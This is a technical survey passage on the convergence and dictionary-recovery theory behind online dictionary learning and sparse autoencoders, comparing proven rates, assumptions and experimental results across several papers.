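The theorem of Mairal and colleagues gives no convergence rate, so it cannot be used to work out how many examples are enough. Mairal extended the approach to a much wider class of surrogates in *Stochastic Majorization-Minimization Algorithms for Large-Scale Optimization* (2013). For convex problems, he proved that the expected error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, or like $1/t$ if the objective curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. For non-convex problems, which include dictionary learning, he again proved convergence to stationary points without a rate.

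Lyu (2022) gave the first convergence rates in *Stochastic Regularized Majorization-Minimization with Weakly Convex and Multi-Convex Surrogates*. He measures progress by the optimality gap, which is the steepest rate at which any allowed change of the dictionary could lower the objective. The gap is zero at a stationary point and equals the length of the gradient away from the boundary of the allowed set. His results bound the smallest gap among all dictionaries up to step $t$, but not the gap of the last dictionary, which a user normally keeps.

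The rates depend on how much weight $w_t$ the algorithm gives to each new example when it averages the surrogates:

$$\hat f_t = (1 - w_t)\,\hat f_{t-1} + w_t\, g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the new example's contribution. The original algorithm has $w_t = 1/t$, which makes $\hat f_t$ a plain average. Slower decay favours recent examples. In general, the squared gap is at most of order

$$\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{t} w_k\Big)^{-1}$$

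so larger weights give a faster rate, up to a limit. If the weights are too large, the average covers too few examples to represent the expected cost. For the empirical cost, Lyu's analysis permits weights just below $t^{-1/2}$. For the expected cost it generally requires weights just below $t^{-3/4}$, unless every dictionary along the way lies strictly inside the allowed set. This exception seldom helps in dictionary learning, because the L1 penalty pushes atoms to their maximum length, which is the boundary.

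The remaining assumptions resemble the earlier ones. The allowed dictionaries form a bounded convex set, the data are bounded, the loss on each example is smooth in the dictionary, and the surrogates curve upward by at least a fixed amount, as assumption B would ensure. Lyu relaxes two conditions by allowing the surrogate to be minimized inexactly and allowing the examples to depend on one another if the dependence fades exponentially fast.

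The table omits logarithmic factors, except in the row for weights of $1/t$, where the rate itself is logarithmic. The last column is based on the squared gap, which must fall to a quarter of its value for the gap to halve.

| Method and cost | Weights | Squared gap after $t$ examples | Data needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate method, empirical cost | $t^{-1/2}$ | $t^{-1/2}$ | 16 times as much |
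| Surrogate method, expected cost | $t^{-3/4}$ | $t^{-1/4}$ | 256 times as much |
| Surrogate method, expected cost, never at the boundary | $t^{-1/2}$ | $t^{-1/2}$ | 16 times as much |
| Surrogate method with the original weights, either cost | $1/t$ | $1/\log t$ | $t^4$ instead of $t$ |
| Projected gradient descent, expected cost | none | $t^{-1/2}$ | 16 times as much |

The bound is very weak for the original weights. The sum of $1/k$ up to $t$ is about $\log t$, which rises only from 13.8 to 20.7 between a million and a billion examples, so the guaranteed gap shrinks by just 18% over that range. Weights near $t^{-3/4}$ would guarantee stationarity faster, shrinking the gap by more than half, but they would also weaken the guarantee that the dictionary stays where it is. The dictionary can move by an amount proportional to $w_t$, so these weights permit longer steps. Repeating the path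 calculation with weights of $t^{-3/4}/\log t$ gives a path of roughly $30c$ between a million and a billion examples, compared with $6.9c$ for the original weights.

The last row of the table comes from Alacaoglu and Lyu (2022), *Convergence of First-Order Methods for Constrained Nonconvex Optimization with Dependent Data*. They showed that the slow rate for the expected cost is avoidable even when a problem has both constraints and dependent data. Projected stochastic gradient descent achieves the faster rate under similar assumptions, as does a version of AdaGrad, a method that adapts its step size to past gradients. They also applied both kinds of method to online matrix factorization. Ordinary gradient methods therefore have the better guarantee for the expected cost, which is what matters in one-pass training.

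These are all upper bounds, and the methods can rank differently in practice. Lyu compared the surrogate method, with its original $1/t$ weights, against AdaGrad and projected gradient descent with and without momentum. Each method learned recurring patterns from 300 small pieces of Facebook friendship networks in a single pass. Although the $1/t$ weights have the weakest bound, the surrogate method reduced the reconstruction error fastest in every case except the smallest pieces, where AdaGrad was faster. Mensch and colleagues varied the exponent of the weights on two datasets and found the fastest convergence between $t^{-0.85}$ and $t^{-0.95}$. This range lies between the original $1/t$ and the $t^{-3/4}$ that gives the best bound for the expected cost.

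## Which premises of the theorem hold for sparse autoencoders

SAE training violates most premises of the convergence theorem for online dictionary learning. Some violations matter little because later proofs allow for them. Others change which solutions training can approach, or let the dictionary stop changing before it reaches a solution.

| Premise of the theorem | Ordinary SAE training |
|---|---|
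| The examples are bounded | Holds |
| The examples are independent draws from one distribution | Holds roughly, if the shuffling is good |
| Each example gets its best code | Fails, because an encoder approximates the code |
| The sparsity penalty is L1 | Holds for L1 SAEs, fails for TopK and JumpReLU |
| Every atom stays in use (assumption B) | Fails when features die |
| Every best code is unique by a margin (assumption C) | Doubtful when features nearly duplicate each other |
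| Each dictionary minimizes the surrogate | Fails, because an optimizer takes a gradient step instead |

The premise that the data is bounded is easy to verify. A language model has a finite vocabulary and reads a limited number of tokens at a time, so it can produce only finitely many activations, and the length of the longest is a bound. But this bound may be far above the typical length. In the training data of *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026), the longest activations were about 15 times the median length. Their squared length is therefore about 225 times that of a median activation, so a few of them can dominate the reconstruction error. The paper caps lengths near the 95th percentile before training its SAEs.

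Requiring SAE coefficients to be non-negative does not violate the theorem's premises either. Mairal and colleagues list this constraint among the variants their algorithm can handle under the same assumptions.

### How much error in the codes the theorem tolerates

The proof needs exact codes because they make the surrogate touch the true loss at the current dictionary. If the code $z_t$ for a new example is not the best one, the surrogate's term for that example is too high there by

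$$\varepsilon_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x_t - D_{t-1}z_t\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z_t\rVert_1 - \ell(x_t, D_{t-1})$$

Mensch, Mairal and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Subsampling for Factorizing Huge Matrices*, proved that convergence survives such errors if they vanish fast enough. Suppose the algorithm gives example $t$ the weight $t^{-u}$, with $u$ between 3/4 and 1. The errors must then go to zero with probability one, and for some $\eta > 0$ their expected size must satisfy

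$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_t] = O\big(t^{-2(1-u)-\eta}\big)$$

This rate is slow. With $u = 0.917$, the value in their experiments, the error has to shrink by slightly more than a factor of three between step one million and step one billion, though it must still reach zero in the limit. The same proof no longer requires the new dictionary to minimize the surrogate, provided that each update removes, on average, at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the minimum. One pass through the atoms meets this condition, which justifies a shortcut that Mairal and colleagues had used without proof.

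The algorithm in the 2017 paper also shows what happens when the errors persist. To save time, it computes each code from a random subset of the example's coordinates. In the simplest version, each code depends only on the coordinates visible at that step, so the errors never shrink and the guarantee no longer holds. In tests, the dictionary approached a stationary point but could then oscillate around it. Two other versions average their estimates over repeated visits to the same example, which makes the errors vanish and restores the guarantee. These versions need a stored dataset, so only the simplest version works in a one-pass stream, where each example arrives only once.

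### Why an encoder's error need not vanish

When an encoder supplies the codes, the average of $\varepsilon_t$ is called the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), it is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough to return the best code for every activation and training finds that encoder. More training can help only with the second condition.

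An encoder can fail to find the best coefficients even when the dictionary has only two atoms. Suppose these are $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and non-negative codes. The best coefficient for the first atom is 0.9 at $x = (1, 0)$, 1.9 at $(2, 0)$ and 0.9 at $(1, -1)$. A ReLU encoder computes this coefficient as $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$, and these three values force $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -0.1$. At $x = (1, 1)$ the encoder therefore returns 0.9, but the best coefficient is zero because the second atom points exactly along this activation and accounts for it alone. The error arises because ReLU and JumpReLU encoders both compute each coefficient without reference to the others.

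TopK does better here because it keeps only the $k$ largest feature values. With $k = 1$ and encoder rows equal to the atoms, it selects the correct atom for all four activations. With larger $k$, it can still get the coefficients wrong. To return exact coefficients for any sum of a few atoms, feature $i$'s encoder row would need an inner product of 1 with its own atom and 0 with every atom that can appear alongside it. No such row exists if those other atoms span the whole space, which can easily happen when there are more atoms than dimensions.

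*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder with one linear layer followed by a nonlinearity must have a nonzero amortisation gap. The theorem assumes sparse codes with up to $K \geq 2$ nonzero entries, which a matrix compresses into fewer dimensions while still allowing a suitable solver to recover every code. It concerns all such codes at once, so an encoder might still do well on the narrower range of combinations in real activations. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a probabilistic model in which features are either on or off and the data contain Gaussian noise. If a feature's atom is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other atom, no function of a single projection of the activation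 gives the exact probability that the feature is on. This result covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders but not TopK.

The gap appears in experiments, but how much it matters varies between them. O'Neill and colleagues generated data with 16 true features in 8 dimensions, 3 active at a time. Classical sparse coding, which solves for each code iteratively, matched the true codes over 10% better than an SAE did, and its dictionary was about 10% better. On GPT-2 activations the advantage was less clear. After 406 million tokens, sparse coding used about half as many active features as the SAE but had a higher reconstruction error, and its features were about as interpretable. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they tuned their sparse coding method poorly.

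Other researchers kept an SAE's learned dictionary and replaced only the encoder. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a solver that adds one atom at a time and refits all the coefficients after each addition. For the paper's most compressed dictionaries, this recovered most of the performance lost relative to larger dictionaries, measured by how well the language model predicts text from the reconstructions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the codes identify the true features in new combinations. Solving for the codes on the SAE's dictionary did not close the gap, because many of the dictionary's directions were badly wrong. With the true dictionary, the same solver was nearly perfect. The gap also persisted across training set sizes.

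The two findings are compatible because a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without containing the true features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' result suggests that improving the codes after training is too late to fix the dictionary, which would make sense if encoder errors distort the dictionary updates during training. Exact codes did not fully solve the problem in their experiments. Classical dictionary learning produced better dictionaries than SAEs on small problems, but both failed when the number of true features was large.

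Exact codes are also slow to compute. In the *Expander* paper's timings on one GPU, the trained encoder processed 1.8 million tokens per second and the solver processed 13,000. At those speeds, coding 8 billion activations once would take 74 minutes with the encoder and about a week with the solver.

An amortisation gap does not prevent an SAE from converging. It means that the target is different. Ignoring offsets and limits on column length, a stationary point of the dictionary learning cost satisfies the first condition below, where $z^*$ is the best code, while a stationary point of the SAE loss satisfies the second, where $z$ is the encoder's output:

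$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x - Dz^*)\,z^{*\top}\big] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(x - Dz)\,z^{\top}\big] = 0$$

A dictionary can meet either condition without meeting the other, so an SAE whose loss has settled may still have a dictionary far from any that the classical theorem describes.

### Penalties that count active features

TopK limits the number of nonzero coefficients (the L0 norm), and JumpReLU penalizes it. Mairal and colleagues had no convergence theory for such penalties, and they preferred L1 partly because it had behaved better in practice.

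When the number of active atoms is limited, a small change in the activation can make the best code jump. If the dictionary is the identity matrix and only one atom may be active, the best code for $x = (1, 0.99)$ is $(1, 0)$, and for $x = (0.99, 1)$ it is $(0, 1)$. With an L1 penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ instead, the codes would be $(0.9, 0.89)$ and $(0.89, 0.9)$, which are as close together as the activations. At $x = (1, 1)$ the two one-atom codes are equally good, but one gives a gradient that tilts the first atom toward the activation and the other gives a gradient that tilts the second. The loss therefore has a kink there, and the proof's formula for the gradient no longer applies.

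The more general theorem of Mensch and colleagues does not cover this case, because it requires the difference between the surrogate and the loss to be differentiable. If activations have a smooth distribution, exact ties have probability zero and averaging may smooth out the kinks. A convergence proof may then be possible under extra conditions.

In a TopK SAE, a small change in the encoder's weights can also change which features it selects, which can make the reconstruction and the loss jump. The gradient doesn't account for these jumps because it is computed with the current selection held fixed.

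### Dead and rare features

Assumption B requires every atom's average squared coefficient to stay above a positive constant. A dead feature's coefficient is always zero, so its average falls toward zero and the assumption fails. The reconstruction error then no longer depends on the direction of the feature's decoder column. In gradient training, the column stays roughly where it was when the feature died. It therefore appears to have converged when checkpoints are compared, so measurements of dictionary convergence should exclude dead features.

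Rare features barely satisfy the assumption. A feature that activates once in 10 million tokens, with a coefficient of 1, has an average squared coefficient of $10^{-7}$. With a constant this small in assumption B, the theorem's bound on the size of the dictionary's steps does almost nothing to rule out large steps.

Rarity also slows learning. Vafaii and colleagues analyse a decoder trained by gradient descent while the codes stay fixed. If $D^*$ is the best dictionary for those codes and $\bar{A}$ is the average of $zz^{\top}$, the dictionary moves according to

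$$\dot{D} = -\eta\,(D - D^*)\,\bar{A}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The matrix $\bar{A}$ corresponds to $A_t/t$, whose smallest eigenvalue appears in assumption B. If the $i$-th most common of $n$ features is active in proportion to $1/i$, the slowest direction takes at least $n$ times as long to learn as the fastest. The optimizer Adam, which most SAEs use, adjusts the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients. This reduces the ratio, but under simplifying assumptions it remains at least $\sqrt{n}$. With 65,536 features the two lower limits are 65,536 and 256.

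Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of $\bar{A}$ removes the difference. The classical algorithm makes a similar correction when it divides each atom's update by $A_t[j,j]$, so SAE training lost a useful property when it switched to ordinary gradient methods. Two recent papers restore it. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* corrected only the decoder updates of a TopK SAE, and average cosine similarity between learned and planted features rose from 0.167 to 0.480 over three seeds, a large gain but still a poor match.

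Vafaii and colleagues combined the correction with iterative codes in a model called BeFOND. They trained it on Gemma 2 2B activations with 524,288 features and tested how well single features detect concepts. BeFOND matched a released Gemma Scope SAE after about 6 million activations, compared with 8 billion for Gemma Scope. This ratio of more than 1,000 exaggerates the method's benefit, because a TopK variant with an ordinary encoder also matched Gemma Scope, with a score of 0.774, after 50 million activations. The test apparently needs little data. BeFOND scored 0.789 with the same 50 million, but it changes both the codes and the updates, so the result does not isolate the effect of either.

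One of the two standard remedies for dead features is resampling, which periodically gives them new weights. O'Neill and colleagues pointed dead features in random directions every 15,000 steps, and their SAE still finished with 11% dead features. Resampling leaves the loss function unchanged, but the theorem does not cover the sudden jumps it causes in the weights. If resampling eventually stops, these jumps don't prevent a convergence theorem from applying afterward, starting from the current weights.

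The other remedy, the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, changes the objective. It adds a second term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert (x - \hat{x}) - \hat{e}\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is a reconstruction of the remaining error $x - \hat{x}$ from the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead features with the largest pre-activations, and $\alpha$ is a small constant. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses synthetic data with known features, sets $k_{\text{aux}}$ to half the activation's dimension and reduces the extra term when fewer than $k_{\text{aux}}$ features are dead. Whether a feature counts as dead depends on its recent history, so the total loss is not a fixed function of the weights. Once every feature is alive, the extra term disappears, leaving the original objective. In Gao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 with about 2 million features, the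 number of dead features spiked early and then generally fell when they used the auxiliary loss, the parallel initialization of encoder and decoder, or both.

Mairal and colleagues proposed a repair, a small penalty on the squared size of the dictionary, but it helps SAEs less. Many SAEs fix the length of every decoder column at one, which makes the penalty constant and leaves a dead column's direction arbitrary. *SplInterp* (2025) tested weight decay, a penalty of this type, on SAEs and found only a minor effect on the final test loss with either ReLU or TopK.

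### Near-duplicate features

Assumption C guarantees that each activation has one best code. An SAE's encoder always returns a single code, but near-duplicate features still leave the weights undetermined. Suppose two features in an L1 SAE have the same decoder column. Let their encoder rows be $s\,w$ and $(1-s)\,w$, with offsets $s\,b$ and $(1-s)\,b$. For any $s$ between 0 and 1, their coefficients add up to the same total, so the reconstruction and the penalty stay the same and the weights can drift along this line indefinitely.

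Mairal and colleagues' remedy for assumption C, a small penalty on the squared coefficients, would favour the even split $s = 1/2$, but standard SAE losses do not include it. TopK discourages duplicates because two copies of a feature take up two of the $k$ places, and a different feature in the second place would usually reduce the error more. Strong overlap without exact duplication is normal in classical dictionaries. Mairal and colleagues found that learned atoms were generally correlated highly enough to make some simple solvers much slower.

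### Adam and the learning-rate schedule

Unlike the theorem's algorithm, gradient methods need a schedule of learning rates. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro gave the classical conditions on the learning rates $\delta_t$ in 1951:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\delta_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\delta_t^2 < \infty$$

The first condition lets the weights move as far as they need to, and the second ensures that the noise from random minibatches eventually averages out. A learning rate proportional to $1/t$ satisfies both.

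A constant rate violates the second condition. Suppose the loss in one direction is $\tfrac{1}{2}h\theta^2$, with its minimum at zero, and each gradient contains independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \delta h)\,\theta_t - \delta\,\xi_t$$

where $\xi_t$ is the noise. Each step pulls $\theta$ toward zero and also adds new noise, and the two effects balance when the variance of $\theta$ is about $\delta\sigma^2/2h$. The weight keeps fluctuating around the solution and never settles. Reducing the rate from $3 \times 10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$ makes the variance 300 times smaller and the typical fluctuation about 17 times smaller.

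SAE runs end after a fixed number of steps, so they violate the first condition. Under plain gradient descent without noise, the fraction of the initial distance that remains along a direction with curvature $h$ is about $e^{-h\sum\delta_t}$. *SynthSAEBench* trains on 200 million samples in minibatches of 1,024, with a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ that falls linearly to zero over the final third, so its rates sum to about 49. Training would then cover over 99% of the distance along a direction with $h = 0.1$, but only about 5% along one with $h = 0.001$. Adam reduces this disparity, but a direction with little signal can still be far from its solution when training ends.

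A learning rate near zero stops both the fluctuation around a solution and the progress toward one. Under Adam, noise alone moves each weight by roughly $\delta\sqrt{N}$ in $N$ steps if nothing pulls it back. Over 10,000 steps, this is 0.03 at a rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ and 0.0001 at $10^{-6}$. A decoder column of length one in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries of typical size 0.02, so noise at the higher rate could turn an unconstrained column in a completely different direction. At the lower rate, noise would turn the column by about 0.3 degrees, and steady progress toward a better direction would also be 300 times slower. Comparing checkpoints from the end of a run with such a low rate therefore reveals little.

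A better test would compare checkpoints from before the decay, or the final dictionaries of a short run and a much longer one. Averaging the weights over a period of training at a constant learning rate would also help, because it cancels much of the fluctuation without stopping the underlying movement. A difference between the averages of two distant periods would then indicate drift. No one appears to have published measurements of how learning-rate decay or weight averaging affects the stability of SAE features.

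### Theory of the SAE loss itself

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analysed the loss of SAEs and related networks as a function of both the encoder and the decoder. They assume that each activation is a sum of true concept directions with non-negative strengths, and they group the possible encoders by which concepts activate which features. Within each group, a simplified version of the loss is convex in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is fixed. Classical dictionary learning has the same structure, with codes in place of the encoder.

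They then prove that the simplified loss has many spurious partial minima. A partial minimum is a point where changing only the decoder, or only the encoder within its group, does not lower the loss. It is spurious if a better solution exists elsewhere. In their example, the concepts $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ occur equally often but never together. The SAE has two features and keeps only the stronger one. Feature 1 has the encoder row $(1, 1)$ and the decoder column $(1/2, 1/2)$, and feature 2 is dead, with all weights zero. Both concepts activate feature 1 with strength 1, so the SAE reconstructs both as $(1/2, 1/2)$. Each has a squared error of 1/2, for a total loss of 1, and both gradients are zero. The correct solution, with one feature per concept, has a loss of zero.

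This trap is a local minimum. A single live feature cannot reconstruct two perpendicular concepts with a total loss below 1, and a small change to feature 2 has no effect because feature 1 is still selected. Resampling can move the model out of this minimum. If it gives feature 2 the encoder row $(2, 0)$, feature 2 is selected whenever the first concept appears, and adjusting the decoder then brings the loss to zero.

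According to the general theorem, whenever an encoder can assign concepts to features so that two or more concepts share one feature, a partial minimum with positive loss exists for that assignment. The SAE has at least as many features as concepts, so any such assignment leaves at least one feature dead. At some of these partial minima, changing the encoder and decoder together would lower the loss, and the noise in minibatch training may be enough to move the weights away from them.

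To test the idea on a real model, Tang and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 features on about 123 million activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The run with resampling reached a lower final loss than the run without it. This fits their explanation, but reactivating dead features would lower the loss even if the run without resampling had not been at a spurious minimum.

The theory's main weakness is how sparse the concepts must be. The simplified loss counts only activations that contain a single concept, and the analysis omits the encoder and decoder offsets. Tang and colleagues show that the simplified loss differs from the true one by at most

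$$n^2\,C\,(1-S)^2$$

where $n$ is the number of concepts, $C$ is the largest possible squared error, and $1 - S$ is the highest probability that any one concept is present. If every concept is equally common, $n(1-S)$ is the average number present per activation, and the bound is $C$ times the square of that number. It is informative only when the average is well below one, so that most activations contain no concept at all. The SAE that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-4o's base model has 64 active features per token. If the number of concepts were similar, the bound would be 4,096 times the largest possible error.

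*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves a more favourable result in the same limit of extreme sparsity. If the SAE has enough features and no two concept directions have a positive inner product, the true concepts are a global minimum of the loss. The theorem does not establish that training can reach this minimum.

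## When training recovers the true dictionary

A training run can approach a stationary point, and even reconstruct its data almost perfectly, without learning the directions that generated the data. Proofs that training recovers these directions assume that they exist and that the data combine them in a suitable way, so the proofs cover a much narrower class of data than the convergence theorem of Mairal and colleagues.

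### What counts as recovery

Suppose each activation is $x = D^* z^*$, where $D^*$ is a true dictionary of $n$ atoms of length one and $z^*$ is a sparse code. Since the order and signs of the atoms are arbitrary, a learned dictionary $D$ recovers $D^*$ to within $\delta$ if there are a reordering $\pi$ and signs $\sigma_i = \pm 1$ such that

$$\lVert \sigma_i\, d_{\pi(i)} - d^*_i \rVert_2 \le \delta \quad \text{for every } i$$

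SAE coefficients are non-negative, which fixes the signs. For unit vectors, a distance of $\delta$ corresponds to a cosine similarity of $1 - \delta^2/2$, so a similarity of 0.95 means a distance of about 0.32.

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) tested recovery on 262,144 examples generated in 64 dimensions from 256 known features, with four to eight active per example on average. Ordinary L1 SAEs reconstructed these examples almost perfectly, but none of 200 runs recovered the dictionary. In every setting, fewer than 4% of the true features had their own learned feature with a similarity of at least 0.95, and the median best similarity was about 0.5 to 0.7. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing, and full-batch and minibatch updates led to the same plateau.

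The SAEs' codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones, with more than 64 features active on an average example in every setting. Since 64 independent directions span a 64-dimensional space, the SAEs could reconstruct the data without finding the true features.

### Incoherence and the limit on active atoms

The simplest test for whether an activation contains atom $i$ is to take their inner product:

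$$d_i^{*\top} x = z^*_i + \sum_{j \neq i} z^*_j\; d_i^{*\top} d_j^*$$

The sum is interference from the other active atoms, and it stays small if the atoms overlap little and few are active at once. A dictionary is $\mu$-incoherent if the inner product of any two distinct atoms has absolute value at most $\mu/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the dimension. For 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.1, so $\mu$ is about 6.

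If $k$ atoms are active with coefficients near 1, the interference can reach about $k\mu/\sqrt{d}$. To keep it well below 1, the main recovery theorems for streaming algorithms require $k$ to be at most a small constant times

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\mu \log d}$$

With $d = 4{,}096$, this expression is 7.7 for $\mu = 1$ and 1.3 for $\mu = 6$, while many SAEs have dozens of active features. Plascencia's data also exceed the limit, since with $d = 64$ the expression is at most about 2 for $\mu = 1$. The failed recoveries therefore do not contradict the theorems.

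### Two streaming algorithms that recover the dictionary

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, proved recovery for an algorithm that resembles an SAE with the same weights in its encoder and decoder. At each step it takes $p$ new examples, computes their codes with one matrix multiplication and a threshold, and updates the dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{threshold}_{C/2}(D^{\top}x), \qquad D \leftarrow D + \frac{\eta}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} (x_i - Dz_i)\,\mathrm{sign}(z_i)^{\top}$$

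The threshold sets every entry with magnitude below $C/2$ to zero, where $C$ is the smallest magnitude a nonzero true coefficient can have. If $D$ is close enough to $D^*$, this almost always finds the right atoms with the right signs, and the update then moves each column of $D$ toward its true atom.

The theorem assumes that at most $k$ atoms are active in each example. Each atom must be active with probability of order $k/n$ and each pair with probability of order $k^2/n^2$, roughly as if atoms were active independently and equally often. The nonzero coefficients must have mean zero and variance one, rarely take extreme values, and be pairwise independent given which atoms are active. The dictionary must be incoherent, and its atoms must not cluster around a few directions. The number of atoms $n$ may be at most a constant multiple of $d$, although a stricter limit on $k$ would allow more.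 SAE features violate at least two of these conditions, since their coefficients are never negative and some features are active thousands of times less often than others.

Each column of the starting dictionary must also lie within a small constant times $1/\log d$ of its true atom. If that constant were 1, the permitted distance in 4,096 dimensions would be 0.12, a cosine similarity of 0.993. A random direction's best match among 65,536 random atoms typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.07. The theorem therefore describes the last stage of learning. Arora and colleagues supply a separate procedure that provably finds a suitable starting dictionary under their data model, but SAE training does not include such a procedure.

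From such a start, the expected squared distance of each column $i$ after $s$ steps satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert d_i^{(s)} - d_i^*\rVert^2 \le (1-\tau)^s\, \lVert d_i^{(0)} - d_i^*\rVert^2 + O(k/d)$$

for some $\tau$ between 0 and 1/2. The error shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor of order $\sqrt{k/d}$. With unlimited examples at each step the guaranteed floor is lower, of order $k/d$, but still not zero. The one-step encoder causes this remaining error, because its coefficients contain interference even when it selects the right atoms.

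Rambhatla, Li and Haupt (2019), in *NOODL*, removed the floor by improving the codes. Their algorithm starts from the same thresholded code and then refines it repeatedly:

$$z \leftarrow \mathrm{threshold}_{\theta}\big(z - \eta_z D^{\top}(Dz - x)\big)$$

Each repetition reduces the reconstruction error and removes small coefficients. The errors in both the dictionary and the codes then shrink geometrically toward zero. The data model is essentially the same, with $\mu$ at most of order $\log d$. The table omits logarithmic factors in the number of examples.

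| | Arora and colleagues | Rambhatla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How the codes are computed | One multiplication and a threshold | Repeated refinement |
| Active atoms per example | Up to order $\sqrt{d}/(\mu\log d)$ | The same |
| Distance of the starting columns | Up to order $1/\log d$ | The same |
| New examples per step | Order $nk$ | Order $nk^2$ |
| Guaranteed final error per column | Order $\sqrt{k/d}$ | Zero in the limit |

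Other proofs relax some of these conditions. Rambhatla and colleagues cite a method by Barak and colleagues that permits many more active atoms but can take exponential time. They also cite a proof by Chatterji and Bartlett that allows random starting dictionaries but relies on an effect that appears only in very high dimensions.

### The sample bounds at the size of an SAE

Consider an SAE with $d = 4{,}096$, $n = 65{,}536$ and $k = 64$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are

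$$nk \approx 4.2 \text{ million}, \qquad nk^2 \approx 268 \text{ million}$$

new activations per step. If the squared error fell by a quarter at each step, reducing the distance from 0.12 to 0.01 would take 18 steps. The second bound would then require about 4.8 billion activations, similar to a Gemma Scope run. The first theorem would guarantee no improvement at all, because its floor of $\sqrt{64/4096} = 0.125$ is slightly above the starting distance.

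These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, and a practitioner cannot use them to decide how much data to collect. The constants are unknown, a single hidden factor of $\log n$ would multiply the requirement by 11, and 64 active features exceed the sparsity limit.

The bounds also overstate how many examples each step needs when the data fit the model. In one set of simulations, Rambhatla and colleagues used 1,500 atoms in 1,000 dimensions and 5,000 examples per step. Their algorithm converged to the true dictionary even with 100 active atoms, for which $nk^2$ is 15 million. In smaller tests with three active atoms, recovery began to succeed at about one new example per atom per step. If that ratio held for 65,536 atoms, each step would need about 65,536 examples, roughly half the minibatch that Gao and colleagues typically used.

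### Why the proofs use fresh samples

Both proofs use new examples at every step to keep the data independent of the current dictionary. They first show that the expected update points toward the true dictionary, and then that the actual update, an average over $p$ examples, is close to the expected one. The second part relies on standard bounds for averages of independent terms, which apply because the dictionary can be treated as fixed when the examples are new. If examples were reused, the dictionary would already depend on their chance patterns, and these bounds would no longer hold.

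The average of $p$ examples of pure noise, with variance one in each of $d$ directions, points in a meaningless direction. Along that direction, the average of the same examples is about $\sqrt{d/p}$, while the average of $p$ new examples is typically about $1/\sqrt{p}$. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $p$ equal to one million, the two values are 0.064 and 0.001. The direction therefore looks meaningful when tested on the examples used to choose it, but this effect shrinks as $p$ grows.

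Requiring fresh samples makes convergence easier to prove, but it does not show that reusing samples is harmful. Rambhatla and colleagues report that their algorithm also works in practice on a fixed dataset, and say that proving this would take more sophisticated tools to handle the dependence between steps.

### A recovery theorem for an SAE

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) proved that an SAE training algorithm can recover the true dictionary. The algorithm uses the entire stored dataset at every step, and they believe it is the first SAE algorithm with a recovery guarantee.

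The practical version, Group Bias Adaptation, controls sparsity by adjusting each feature's encoder bias, instead of using a sparsity penalty or fixing the number of active features. It divides the features into groups and gives each group a target activation frequency. By default there are ten groups, with targets from 10% down to 0.1%. An ordinary optimizer trains the weights, but a separate rule sets the biases. Every 50 steps, the rule lowers the bias of features that are active more often than their target and raises the bias of those active on fewer than one example in a million, which revives dead features.

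In the data model, each activation is a non-negative combination of at most $s$ features, where $s$ stays constant as the problem grows. The feature directions must be incoherent, and features must rarely occur together. For any two features, the share of the first one's examples that also contain the second must be well below $1/\sqrt{n}$. Chen and colleagues prove that the directions are then essentially unique, meaning that any other description of the data that meets the same conditions either has the same directions or splits them into finer ones.

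The limit on co-occurrence is strict. With 65,536 features, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.4%. A feature that is active on 1% of tokens would exceed it even if it were independent of all the others, because it would be active on 1% of the tokens where any other feature is active. In simulations with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 6%.

The recovery theorem covers a simplified algorithm with one group and a fixed bias. It also assumes random Gaussian feature directions, similar frequencies for all features and an output scaled down so far that the SAE's features do not influence one another's training. After a constant number of steps, each true feature then has its own SAE feature, with a cosine similarity that approaches 1 as the problem grows. The SAE doesn't need a good starting dictionary, but it must be wide enough for some random starting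 direction to favour each true feature. The required number of SAE features is roughly

$$M \ge n\,(1/f)^{1/h^2}$$

where $f$ is the target activation frequency and $h$ measures the strength of the feature's coefficients. If every example contains $s$ equally strong features, then $1/h^2 = s$. With $s = 3$ and $f = 0.01$, the SAE would need a million times as many features as the data.

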